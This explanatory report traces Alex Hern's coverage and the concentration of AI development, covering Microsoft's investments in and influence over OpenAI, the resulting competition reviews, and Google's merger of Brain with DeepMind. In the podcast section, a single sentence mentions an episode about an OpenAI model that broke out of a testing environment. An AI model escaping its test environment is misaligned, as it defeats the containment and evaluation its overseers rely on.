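# Alex Hern on Big Tech concentration and the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership

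## Alex Hern's reporting and the companies he covered

Alex Hern writes about artificial intelligence for The Economist. He previously covered technology for 11 years at the Guardian, where he was UK technology editor. During those years, a handful of large technology companies, above all Microsoft and Google, came to own, fund or supply several of the laboratories that build the most advanced AI systems. Control of a market or technology by a few firms is usually called concentration.

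In 2023, Microsoft made a new multi-billion-dollar investment in OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and Google merged its two AI research groups, DeepMind and Google Brain. Both events did a lot to concentrate AI development in a few large technology companies. By then, computing power had become so expensive that few organisations could pay for it alone. Hern was working at a national newspaper at the time, but establishing which of the resulting coverage was his takes some care.

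*Guardian tech editor Hern is departing* (Roush, 2024) reported Hern's departure from the Guardian in September 2024. He had joined eleven years earlier, in 2013, shortly before Google bought DeepMind. He came from the New Statesman, a political magazine, and had earlier been an economics reporter. AI was one of many subjects Roush lists him as covering at the Guardian, along with malware on mobile phones, privacy on social media, cyber security, virtual reality, search engines and digital ethics.

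Hern covers only AI at The Economist. SXSW London's short biography of him describes his focus as the science and technology of AI, which is narrower than it may sound because other writers at The Economist cover business. The ownership of AI laboratories, and its terms, was a natural subject for a newspaper's technology editor. It is less central to Hern's current job, although his recent interviews suggest he still follows it.

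### What can be attributed to Hern

The Guardian prints its reporters' names on their articles, so authorship of Hern's work there should be easy to establish. One article, "Microsoft's investment in OpenAI may face EU scrutiny, officials say", from January 2024, bears directly on the Microsoft partnership. Search listings show a joint byline for Hern and Lisa O'Carroll. Hern's Guardian articles, including this one, were not available to consult, so the facts about the EU's interest in the deal come from other outlets and not from his and O'Carroll's account.

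The article, written by two people, reports what a regulator might do, and its headline attributes the claim to officials. It is not Hern's own verdict on whether Microsoft had too much power over OpenAI. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU looking at Microsoft’s OpenAI investment* (2024) confirms that on 9 January 2024 the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, said it was checking whether it could review the investment under its competition rules.

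Filling the gap with the rest of the Guardian's coverage from the period is the most likely source of false attributions. According to search listings, Dan Milmo wrote the paper's January 2023 report on Microsoft's investment, and Chris Stokel-Walker wrote its February 2023 newsletter on the race between Google and Microsoft. Hern wrote neither piece, though both cover subjects readers would associate with him.

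The Economist presents a different difficulty, because it leaves almost all its articles unsigned. In an account of its practices archived in October 2021, the paper traces the habit to its founder, James Wilson, who wrote nearly all of the first few issues himself but used "we", as if he had a staff. Anonymity now makes the work of many people read more like the work of one. Journalists often write articles together, editors rewrite some pieces heavily, and the staff debate the leaders (the paper's opinion articles) in weekly meetings open to all of them. The Economist says its articles are often the work of a "hive mind". The practice continued in February 2026, when Tani (2026), in *Storied, faceless, and stubbornly profitable*, described the house style as having no bylines and a single voice.

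Even if someone correctly worked out that Hern had drafted an article on AI, that would not show that he held every opinion in it. Colleagues may have supplied some of the opinions, and an editor may have sharpened the rest.

The Economist lists Hern among the participants in a discussion of AI risk in its notes to an episode of Babbage, its science and technology podcast. The notes also link to an article of 19 February 2026 about Britain as the closest thing the world has to an AI safety inspector, but do not name its author. The link is very weak evidence of authorship, and the article ran in the Britain section, which has its own writers. Hern may well have written it, though, because the subject is squarely within his beat.

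The rule has exceptions. Special reports, which are collections of articles on one topic published every month or so, almost always have a single author, who is named once at the start. Retiring editors sign a farewell editorial. The Economist also identifies its journalists in audio and video, which is the exception relevant here.

A podcast is better evidence of what Hern says because he is the one speaking. The Economist also publishes transcripts of its podcasts, so a reader can check the exact words and who said them. The episode notes are much less useful. They list "guests and hosts" together, without separating the person who asked the questions from the people who answered, and the summary at the top is unsigned promotional copy. If that summary calls a technology alarming, the word may not be Hern's. He is also listed for episodes on red-light therapy and low-energy cooling, where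 he may have done little more than present.

The notes for The Economist's *OpenAI's alarming escape*, an episode about an OpenAI model that broke out of a testing environment, describe Hern as the paper's AI writer and direct listeners to his interview about AI regulation with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Another episode draws on his interview with Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral AI. Mensch is betting against a "winner-takes-all" contest among the biggest firms. He expects smaller models to prove more valuable, particularly ones that customers can adapt and whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download, and he wants AI built and served closer to its users. Hern evidently thought this argument about concentration was worth a full interview, but that doesn't show he agrees with it.

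The Economist lists Hern alongside a research director at Google DeepMind and Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern AI, in an episode on "world models", AI systems meant to capture how the physical world behaves. So he has had access to the people who run these laboratories and to some of their critics. Only the recordings can show what he concluded from talking to them.

More of this material exists than would have a few years ago. In October 2025 The Economist launched Insider, a twice-weekly video show built around its journalists. *How The Economist captures the young generation in the age of AI* describes the show as a major departure from the paper's text-led, unsigned tradition and says it features 10 to 15 journalists from a newsroom of 300. In April 2026, *The Economist is putting writers in front of the camera* (Roush, 2026) cited a New York Times report that correspondents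 would host further shows in the paper's app from that summer. Part of the pressure is internal, as Tani found that staff had long complained that it was hard to get on television or be hired elsewhere without a public byline.

Hern has also spoken under his own name outside The Economist. He discussed "artificial general intelligence", usually taken to mean AI that can match people across most intellectual work, on the British politics podcast *Oh God, What Now?*. Its producer, Podmasters, advertised the episode with the hosts' questions about how far off such AI is, which jobs it would eliminate, and what would happen if economies began to grow by 30% a year. The advertisement didn't include his answers.

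### The companies

DeepMind is the oldest laboratory in this story, apart from those inside the big companies. Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence, a phrase most researchers then found slightly embarrassing. Hassabis has estimated that such a system could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution and arrive ten times faster, according to a conversation reported by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). Google bought DeepMind in 2014. According to Fortune, Hassabis chose Google even though Meta (then called Facebook) had offered more.

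Google Brain began inside Google in 2011 as a small project on neural networks, programs that learn from examples instead of following rules a programmer has written. It became one of the most productive AI research groups in the world. In 2017, several of its members helped invent the transformer, the design on which ChatGPT and its rivals are based. For nine years, Google had two leading AI laboratories, Google Brain and one it had bought, and they did not always work together.

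OpenAI exists partly because Google bought DeepMind. Fortune reports that the purchase spurred Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, and Sam Altman, then a start-up investor, to join forces. In 2015 they and several researchers founded OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory because they believed no single company should control the most powerful AI. It released ChatGPT in November 2022. By early 2023 OpenAI, founded out of worry about Google, had come to rely on another technology giant, Microsoft. When it announced new investment from Microsoft that year, OpenAI said its non-profit parent would continue to govern it, as the Law Society of Ireland noted.

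Microsoft makes Windows and Office, and its cloud business, Azure, rents out computing power to other companies from its own data centres. It also fought the European competition authorities for years over abuses of its market position.

The Economist has had its own connection to the small group of people at the top of the AI industry. Suleyman joined its board as a non-executive director in 2019 and was still on its list of directors in October 2021. In 2024 he went to Microsoft to run its consumer AI business. Hern arrived at the paper about three years after the date of that list, and the paper has strong protections against interference. Independent trustees must approve the appointment of the editor, and journalists must disclose their own conflicts of interest. There is no sign that the connection affected anything Hern wrote or said.

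### Four terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. GPT-4 was a frontier model when OpenAI released it in March 2023, but it is nowhere near the frontier now. A company that wants to stay at the frontier has to keep paying to build new models, because a single large investment won't keep it there for long.

Most of what it pays for is compute, meaning the chips, data centres and processing time that a developer uses to train and run AI models. Training adjusts a model using vast amounts of data, and the trained model then runs every time someone types a question. A developer pays for a training run whether or not anyone uses the result, but the cost of running a model rises with its popularity, which is a problem for a free chatbot. Fortune (2024) reported that systems such as ChatGPT and Google's Bard had sharply increased demand for cloud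 services, and that OpenAI had become a major customer of Microsoft's cloud business.

Compute also comes from only a few suppliers. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, planned a trip to the United States in January 2024 to meet chief executives including those of Apple, Google's parent Alphabet, and Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI. Fortune (2024) reported that two OpenAI executives were also on her schedule.

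Cloud credits let an investor pay for a stake with the use of its data centres instead of cash, which may cost the investor less. Suppose a cloud company invests $1 billion in a laboratory, with $300 million in cash and $700 million in credits for computing at agreed prices. If supplying that computing costs the company only $400 million, it has spent $700 million on a stake priced at $1 billion. The laboratory also benefits, at least at first, since it was going to spend the money on computing anyway. But it cannot use the credits at a rival data centre with better chips or lower prices, and the longer its engineers build their systems around one supplier, the harder it becomes to leave.

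That dependence makes merger control relevant. Merger control is the power of competition authorities to review deals that give one firm control or influence over another. In the EU, as Fortune explains, officials review such deals under strict deadlines and often ask for remedies, which are changes that address a specific competition concern. They rarely block a deal, and companies generally face no punishment unless they mislead officials or obstruct the process. The rest of competition law covers harmful agreements between firms and abuses by dominant firms, and a company found to have broken those rules can be fined up to 10% of its revenue.

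Merger control also lets an authority step in before any harm has occurred, based on a forecast of what the combined firms would do, whereas an abuse case usually has to wait for the abuse. This is an advantage with a technology that changes as fast as AI, because a five-year case may end with a ruling about products people no longer use.

But the authority first needs a deal that counts as a merger. EU law requires the investor to have gained "decisive influence" over the other company, while British law requires only "material influence", a lower bar. Buying all the shares would easily meet either test, but Microsoft had not done that with OpenAI. In ABC News' *European Union's competition boss signals fresh AI scrutiny for Microsoft-OpenAI deal*, Microsoft later welcomed what it described as the Commission's conclusion that it did not control OpenAI. Neither test depends on how much money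 changes hands, so control can still be disputed even when an investor has put in billions and supplies the computers on which the other company's whole business runs.

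## How Microsoft gained influence over OpenAI without owning it

Microsoft's first deal with OpenAI was a discount on computing. In 2016 OpenAI ran its research on Amazon's cloud, under a contract that gave it $50 million of computing for $10 million, and Microsoft wanted it as a customer. GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 court documents, quoted an email in which Altman told Musk he had negotiated a $50 million "compute donation" from Microsoft over three years. Microsoft gave up some money in the hope of marketing benefits, and Satya Nadella, its chief executive, later described the arrangement in court as a loss leader, Piedmont Exedra (2026) reported.

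Those documents became public because Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft, claiming that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose with Microsoft's help. The filings were selected to support his case, so they are good evidence of what people wrote at the time but weaker evidence about the relationship as a whole.

Microsoft and OpenAI's early relationship was strained. In 2017 OpenAI wanted 10,000 servers to train a system to play the video game Dota 2. A Microsoft executive called the cost a "non-starter", and OpenAI took the project to Google. The following year Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI was treating his company "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", meaning only as a source of chips.

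By the middle of 2019 Scott had changed his mind, largely because of Google. In *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), an email exchange that later became an exhibit in the antitrust case against Google, Scott admitted that he had dismissed OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain while they were competing to win games. Then they used the same infrastructure for language models, and Microsoft could not easily copy the results. Google had published the design of one such model, BERT, but Microsoft still needed about six months to train the large version because its infrastructure was inadequate. That version had 340 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Google, meanwhile, had a year to put BERT into its products and start on bigger models. Scott concluded that Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition in terms of ML [machine learning] scale".

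Nadella forwarded the email to Amy Hood, the finance chief, to explain "why I want us to do this". Bill Gates, who had also received it, disagreed. According to Nadella's deposition, Gates wanted Microsoft to build its own AI.

### Three investments

The companies announced their deal in July 2019. Microsoft invested $1 billion, with an option to invest another $1 billion, and received the exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing and a commercial licence to its technology. The money went into a capped-profit company that OpenAI had set up that March. Such a company caps investors' returns and gives any excess to the non-profit, which keeps control. Hood doubted that the cap would restrict returns much, since it was "larger than 90% of public companies". She expected Microsoft to profit mainly from selling Azure.

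The 2019 agreement also gave Microsoft a veto over some of OpenAI's decisions. GeekWire found an internal OpenAI memo listing "Major Decisions" that needed the approval of investors who had contributed most of the money. These included changes to the company's structure, payments to investors, and any merger or dissolution. Microsoft had contributed 85% of the total, so none of these could happen without its consent. Microsoft could also appoint a director to the non-profit's board. According to *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the final decision on the deal by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, it never used this right, and the 2023 agreements removed it.

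In March 2021 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $2 billion more in OpenAI, which the public did not learn until January 2023. The CMA withheld the exact sum from its published decision, but Quartz (2026) reported it as $2 billion in its coverage of the Musk trial. The new agreement also loosened an important restriction by letting OpenAI commercialise some of the partnership's output, which only Microsoft could do under the 2019 contract.

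Microsoft's money had by then begun to shape OpenAI's plans. Mira Murati, who ran OpenAI's partnerships in 2022, testified that Altman had told her a revenue target of $100 million was important for keeping Microsoft's investment coming. In her notes from the time, she recorded the target as the most-cited goal inside the company that year. Microsoft didn't need a contract clause to have this influence, because OpenAI was asking it for as much as $10 billion more.

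Microsoft invested another $10 billion in OpenAI in January 2023, bringing its total to $13 billion (Bass, 2023). It also agreed to build a series of supercomputers for OpenAI. OpenAI had to buy that computing capacity and run all its models and services on Azure, so some of the investment would return to Microsoft as cloud revenue. Microsoft received a share of OpenAI's profits and an exclusive licence to its technology, except for artificial general intelligence. Both companies could sell products based on the models, and each paid the other part of the resulting revenue. The agreement was to run for about eight years.

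Microsoft took on considerable risk in return. According to GeekWire's report from the trial, Nadella testified that the company could not afford to build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, so its own AI teams were left short of computing power. He called this "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI". In an April 2022 email, he worried that Microsoft might become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had let Microsoft supply the operating system for its personal computers in the 1980s, and Microsoft ended up with the more valuable business.

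### What the capped share was worth

Kahn (2023), in *Who’s getting the better deal in Microsoft’s $10 billion tie-up*, described the profit-sharing terms, drawing on documents and people familiar with the deal. Microsoft would take 75% of OpenAI's profits until it had recovered its $13 billion. It would then take 49% until it had made a further $92 billion, after which its shares would pass to the non-profit.

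Suppose OpenAI made a steady $20 billion a year in profit. (It actually expected a loss of $544 million for 2022.) In the first year Microsoft would take 75% of the first $17.3 billion, which would return its $13 billion, and 49% of the remaining $2.7 billion, or about $1.3 billion. Each year after that it would collect $9.8 billion, until it reached the cap early in the eleventh year and stopped receiving anything. The table applies the same terms to different amounts of total profit.

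| OpenAI's total profits (illustrative) | Microsoft receives | Microsoft's share |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $7.5 billion | 75% |
| $50 billion | $29 billion | 58% |
| $205 billion | $105 billion | 51% |
| $1 trillion | $105 billion | 10.5% |

The cap makes a difference only in the last row. Unless OpenAI became enormously successful, Microsoft had roughly the economic position of a half-owner, and Kahn thought Microsoft would "essentially own OpenAI" for about a decade even if profits grew very fast.

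He may have been too generous about the cap. At the trial, Musk's lawyer produced a January 2023 memo from Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, to its board. It projected a $92 billion return, and a footnote showed that figure rising by 20% a year from 2025. In the example above, a 20% rise would add more than $18 billion to the cap in its first year, nearly twice what Microsoft would collect. At that level of profit, the cap would grow faster than Microsoft's total return, and the non-profit might never get the shares back. Nadella confirmed the memo's figures but pointed out that the return could just as easily have been zero.

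### November 2023

None of this gave Microsoft a say in who ran OpenAI. It had no seat on any OpenAI board and could vote only on the usual investor protections. The non-profit's board of six controlled the company, and on 17 November 2023 it dismissed Altman as chief executive, a decision that had nothing to do with Microsoft. The CMA found that the board had not consulted Microsoft, which had less than an hour's notice before the public announcement.

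By Saturday evening, Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary that could take in Altman. The company estimated that absorbing OpenAI's team would cost about $25 billion, enough to match their pay and the shares they stood to lose. Nadella announced on Sunday night that Altman would lead a new research laboratory at Microsoft. On Monday, a large majority of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow him unless the board reinstated him and resigned. On Tuesday morning, Scott confirmed publicly that Microsoft would hire anyone who came. OpenAI announced Altman's return that night, along with a largely new board.

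Staff who threaten to resign together usually have to worry about their pay and whether they can continue their work elsewhere. Microsoft could settle both worries because it had the money, already ran the computers OpenAI used, and held a licence to the technology. OpenAI's board could remove a chief executive but had no comparable way to keep the company together afterwards.

Microsoft also had some influence over who replaced the directors. Altman texted Nadella, Scott and Smith the names of candidates. Nadella answered "No" to one, and Scott answered "Strong strong no" to another. GeekWire called the exchange "closer to a shadow veto". Nadella later testified that he had objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon board member, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors.

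That description fits Greene and Gordon, neither of whom joined the board, but it does not fit Larry Summers, the former US Treasury secretary. Smith called Summers "too risky", Altman said he would accept him anyway, and Summers got the seat. Nadella said that Altman's side had asked for his opinion and that the board could have ignored it. The CMA, which studied internal documents from both companies, called Microsoft "an influential actor, rather than a driver". It accepted that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but it gave much of the credit to OpenAI's staff and executives. This seems about right, since Microsoft could not prevent the dismissal and probably could not have reversed it alone. With the staff on Microsoft's side, the reversal took only four days.

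### The competition reviews

These events prompted regulators to investigate. Microsoft said publicly that it did not control OpenAI and owned no part of it in the ordinary sense, only a right to a share of its profits. In Britain the lack of ownership hardly mattered, because Microsoft conceded during the inquiry that since 2019 it had had "material influence" over OpenAI, the lower test used there.

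The CMA therefore asked only whether Microsoft had moved from material influence over OpenAI to de facto control, either in November 2023 or through the way the partnership worked day to day. Under British law, de facto control is the ability to determine another company's policy and not merely to affect it, and a move up to that level can count as a new merger. The CMA could no longer act on the original influence because the legal deadline had passed. It had not looked into the 2019 investment at the time, when OpenAI was selling nothing in Britain.

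The evidence it gathered was mixed:

- **Computing.** Microsoft was OpenAI's only supplier for years while OpenAI's needs grew rapidly. The CMA found that this gave Microsoft a means of exerting "significant pressure".
- **Deals with other companies.** In early 2023 OpenAI asked Microsoft about working with a firm whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. But OpenAI did make a deal with Apple. Microsoft offered this as proof of OpenAI's independence, though the CMA noted that Microsoft seemed content with the deal, which makes it weaker proof.
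- **Money.** In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from a group of investors that included Thrive Capital, SoftBank and Nvidia, as well as Microsoft. It depended less on Microsoft afterwards.

OpenAI changed its account during the inquiry. It first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither control nor material influence. In September 2024 it described Microsoft's position over "five critical inputs", which the published decision does not name, and gave examples of how Microsoft had used its leverage. By then OpenAI was planning to restructure and had an interest in reducing Microsoft's rights, so the later account needs as much caution as the earlier one.

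In January 2025, with the inquiry still open, Microsoft gave up part of its exclusivity. For new computing capacity it kept only a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer it the business before going elsewhere. It also let OpenAI build capacity with others, which made possible Stargate, a data-centre venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX that planned to start with $100 billion. On 5 March 2025 the CMA decided that Microsoft had "a high level of material influence" but not control, and that the CMA had no power to review the partnership. It said it reached this view particularly because of the recent changes, and that the decision was not a finding that the partnership raised no competition concerns.

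The CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023), the official case page, lists the first invitation to comment on 8 December 2023 and the formal launch on 4 March 2025. The formal inquiry lasted a day, after about fifteen months of preliminary work. TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* reported that critics suspected government pressure on regulators to favour economic growth had affected the result. The reasons in the decision are enough to explain the outcome without that pressure, but the CMA removed so much evidence from the public version that outsiders cannot properly check them.

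Hern and Lisa O'Carroll reported the European Commission's interest in the partnership in January 2024. The Commission asked whether Microsoft had acquired lasting control of OpenAI and concluded by that summer that it had not. It then turned to the exclusivity terms under the ordinary competition rules.

The US Federal Trade Commission examined more broadly how partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers affected competition. In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, OpenAI and several others to supply information. A year later its staff published a report warning that such deals could make it harder for a developer to change supplier, but the report did not rule on whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI.

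Musk's lawsuit did not settle the matter either. In May 2026 an advisory jury found that he had brought his claims too late. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that the jury never decided whether Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach its charitable duties. The court dismissed the claim against Microsoft (Fortune, 2026).

### The 2025 and 2026 revisions

OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to replace its capped-profit company with a public benefit corporation, which issues ordinary shares but has a stated public purpose alongside profit. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that Microsoft had "zero voting rights" but that its approval rights over major decisions covered the conversion. A funding round led by SoftBank depended on completing the conversion by the end of 2025, so Microsoft could have held up both.

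Morgan Stanley, working for Microsoft, valued OpenAI at between $122 billion and $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, working for OpenAI, valued it at $353 billion. The two companies settled on a 32.5% stake for Microsoft, which new investment reduced to about 27%. OpenAI (2025) valued that stake at roughly $135 billion in its announcement of 28 October 2025. Microsoft could therefore no longer tell regulators that it had no ordinary stake in OpenAI. The new structure also removed the cap on Microsoft's returns, so the calculation in the table no longer applies.

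Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, and OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products would run through 2032. Previously, OpenAI's board could have cut Microsoft off from later models by declaring that OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence. An independent panel would now have to verify any such declaration, and Microsoft would keep its rights to the models even if the panel did so. Six days after the deal closed, OpenAI signed a $38 billion agreement with Amazon, the supplier it had left for Microsoft nine years earlier.

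The companies changed the terms again on 27 April 2026. OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft's licence was no longer exclusive and that OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud provider, although they would normally appear first on Azure. Foley's *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (2026) noted that OpenAI already had agreements with Amazon and Google. Until the April change, however, Microsoft had the exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models to developers through the cloud. In exchange, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of the revenue from OpenAI products that it resells, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft through 2030, regardless of its progress towards general intelligence. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* reported that the rate stays at 20%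 but the total is now capped. GeekWire, citing The Information, put the cap at $38 billion.

The case that Microsoft controlled OpenAI was strongest between January 2023 and January 2025, when Microsoft was OpenAI's only source of computing and by far its largest investor, and could block any change to the company's structure. Even then, the CMA found that Microsoft had influence but not control. Since then, OpenAI has found other suppliers and investors, and Microsoft has used up its most valuable veto to get good terms in OpenAI's conversion. The argument for control is now much weaker, but Microsoft still has plenty of influence through its 27% stake, a licence until 2032 and $250 billion in orders from OpenAI.

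Microsoft has also come to need OpenAI. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, reported that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue from July to September 2026, about 11% of its total and more than it made from Xbox or from search and advertising. When OpenAI could buy computing only from Microsoft, Microsoft could pressure it by withholding supply. Doing so today would risk sending one of Microsoft's largest customers to Amazon or Google.

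## The Google DeepMind merger and the cost of compute

Google owned two laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, so it never had to negotiate for influence over an outside one as Microsoft did. It bought DeepMind for $600 million in January 2014, according to *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article in 1843, The Economist's sister magazine.

The two remained separate, and DeepMind became famous for AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The Next Web reported that DeepMind and the US-based Brain had become rivals. Alba and Love (2023) reported in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* that people inside Google typically saw DeepMind as a group whose ideas might have no direct use in the company's products.

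Having two laboratories can be useful, since they will try different things. It becomes wasteful once both want to train very large models, because each needs thousands of the same chips and has to solve the same engineering problems.

### What DeepMind's founders wanted

DeepMind's founders liked the separation and tried to make it permanent. When they sold the company, they obtained safeguards and ethical review boards. Futurism, summarising the 1843 article, wrote that these might keep artificial general intelligence in the hands of Hassabis and his team if they ever built it. Suleyman was the most eager of DeepMind's leaders to press Google for an ethics and safety board, according to *Book review*, a LessWrong post about *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of the company.

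The founders later asked for more independence. Their proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal structure of the kind non-profit groups use, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized by Singh (2021) in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*. A press account quoted in *DeepMind and Google Brain are merging*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the founders believed such powerful technology "shouldn't be controlled by a single corporate entity". Google replied that this made no sense after all the money it had put in. Alphabet ended the talks in April 2021. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

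OpenAI's founders had set up non-profit control before they took Microsoft's money, whereas DeepMind's founders asked for control after selling to Google. By then they had little left to bargain with, because the technology would stay with Google even if they resigned.

### One unit

On 20 April 2023 Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and Alphabet, merged Google's Brain team with DeepMind. In *Google DeepMind*, he and Hassabis told staff that Brain would leave Google Research and that Hassabis would be chief executive of the combined unit. Jeff Dean, a co-founder of Brain, became chief scientist of both the new unit and Google Research. He would report to Pichai and help lead the most important technical projects, starting with the series of multimodal models that became Gemini. These models handle images and sound as well as text.

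Pichai described Dean's role as "elevated", but two people familiar with the change told Alba and Love that Dean was leaving management and would no longer oversee large teams. Hassabis, DeepMind's leader, was now running most of Google's advanced AI research, two years after he failed to win DeepMind's independence from Google.

Google's stated reasons for the merger were speed and resources. Pichai said one team with Google's computing power behind it would "significantly accelerate" progress. In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis told his staff they needed to work faster and simplify how they made decisions. Both men also said the merger would make AI safer and more responsible, though neither explained how.

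Neither of them mentioned OpenAI, though competition from it was surely the most pressing reason for the merger. ChatGPT's success had reportedly led Google's management to declare a "code red" over its search business. Hassabis was blunter some months after ChatGPT came out, when he told Mallaby "This is wartime" and said that OpenAI and Microsoft had parked their tanks on the lawn.

Computing power remained a reason to centralise. In April 2024, Pichai announced in *Building for our AI future* that Google would further consolidate the teams that build models, and he listed "smarter compute allocation" among the benefits of unifying its AI infrastructure. Even Google, with its data centres, had to choose which projects got the chips, much as Microsoft had to choose between its own researchers and OpenAI.

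Two searches found no article by Hern on the merger, although he was at the Guardian when it happened. Anything he has since written about it for The Economist would probably be unsigned.

### Research and products

The obvious worry was that products would crowd out research, and there were signs of this before the merger. In February 2023 Alphabet said it would move DeepMind from "Other Bets", its category for investments with less immediate impact, to corporate costs, because other parts of the business were now using its technology. Some employees told Bloomberg that Google was compromising on misinformation and other harms to catch up with ChatGPT.

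The worry grew in 2026. On 5 August, Hassabis gave up the chief executive's job to become chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Koray Kavukcuoglu, the unit's chief technology officer, took over daily operations as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai, so DeepMind no longer has its own chief executive. *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, by Pichai and Hassabis, announced that Kavukcuoglu would oversee the Gemini app as well as frontier research. Hassabis had once wanted DeepMind to be an independent body, but he now praised its staff for becoming "the AI engine room of Google".

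Three engineers told Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in California and that the laboratory was losing some independence. Google disputed this, saying that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London and that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and autonomy in research. A few anonymous employees at an unhappy moment are weak evidence of what a whole laboratory thinks, but the reporting lines are better evidence and support the engineers' account.

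One engineer complained that Google had been so concerned with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat that it neglected AI coding while its rivals pulled ahead. Gemini 3.5 Pro then missed three release deadlines. If that account is right, Google had let its existing products determine its research priorities, and this had already hurt even its commercial interests.

In May 2026 some of the London staff tried another way to gain a say, by campaigning for union recognition. The campaign began after Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through Acas, Britain's conciliation service.

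### Why compute favours large firms

Google could merge its laboratories and give them its own data centres. Most AI start-ups have to get their computing power from somebody else, and they need far more of it than they used to. In 2012 AlexNet, the image-recognition system that made neural networks fashionable, ran on two graphics chips in a student's bedroom. MacKenzie (2026), in *AI's Scale*, cites an estimate by two researchers at Epoch AI, a research institute, that the computation used to train leading models has since grown four- to fivefold a year, or at least 64-fold every three years.

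Developers keep buying more computing power because it has worked. In 2020 OpenAI's researchers reported that language models improved smoothly as they increased model size, data and computation. Sam Altman later wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If that is right, raising spending from $10 million to $100 million improves a model as much as raising it from $100 million to $1 billion.

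This can both limit and increase concentration. A rival with a tenth of the leader's money is only one step behind, which may be close enough for many customers. But taking a one-step lead requires ten times the money, which few firms have. MacKenzie suggests that companies continue despite the diminishing returns partly because many people expect a winner-takes-all market, in which even a slightly better model brings disproportionate rewards.

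The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the power of large technology companies, argues more broadly that developers make deals with cloud companies because they cannot train or run large models without the data centres those companies own. The cloud companies receive the developers' spending and, in some deals, a share of their revenue. Anthropic made such deals with Google and Amazon. Mistral made one with Microsoft, although Hern interviewed its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, about his bet against a "winner-takes-all" contest.

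Using smaller cloud companies only partly reduces dependence on Big Tech. The institute points to CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips and has Nvidia as an investor. The filings for its 2025 IPO showed that it was heavily in debt and depended almost entirely on large technology companies, including Microsoft, which it was supposed to compete with.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google also have the data, the staff and the customers. A start-up with an equally good model still has to find users, while Google can offer Gemini to everyone who uses its search engine and Microsoft can add an AI assistant to software that offices already pay for.

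Dean's departure from Google in August 2026 fits the pattern. He left to co-found Discovery Loop, which aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. He told the New York Times that working outside a public company would leave the team free to make choices that were not purely in its financial interest. Alphabet is nevertheless a founding investor. Although few people know more about building large computer systems than Dean, his new company will initially rely on Alphabet for computing.

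The AI Now Institute argues that the cloud companies benefit if compute stays scarce, because they control the supply, and also if models become more efficient, because their costs fall and demand rises to fill the data centres. Economists call this rise in demand the Jevons paradox. The institute applied this reasoning to DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose cheaply trained model caused Nvidia's shares to fall nearly 17% in one day in January 2025. Shares in Amazon, Meta and Apple rose that day, which the institute took as a sign that cheaper models help companies with products and customers.

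An argument that the same firms benefit from both scarcity and plenty is hard to test, and this one omits at least two ways those firms could lose. Customers might run efficient models on their own machines instead of paying a cloud company, or demand might grow too slowly to pay for the data centres. The institute described AI as a technology with "little market demand", which is hard to reconcile with its confidence that demand would absorb any gain in efficiency. So far demand has grown enormously, and Microsoft's $10 billion of revenue from OpenAI in one quarter of 2026 is the kind of gain the institute predicted.

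### The leaked memo

The best-known case against all this came from inside Google. In early April 2023, about two weeks before the merger, Luke Sernau, a senior software engineer, posted a critique on an internal system. Love, Metz and Alba (2023) report in *‘We have no secret sauce’* that colleagues shared it thousands of times. On 4 May Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the text for the consulting firm SemiAnalysis in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, but said they disagreed with it. Futurism noted that Google confirmed the text was authentic but described it as one person's opinion.

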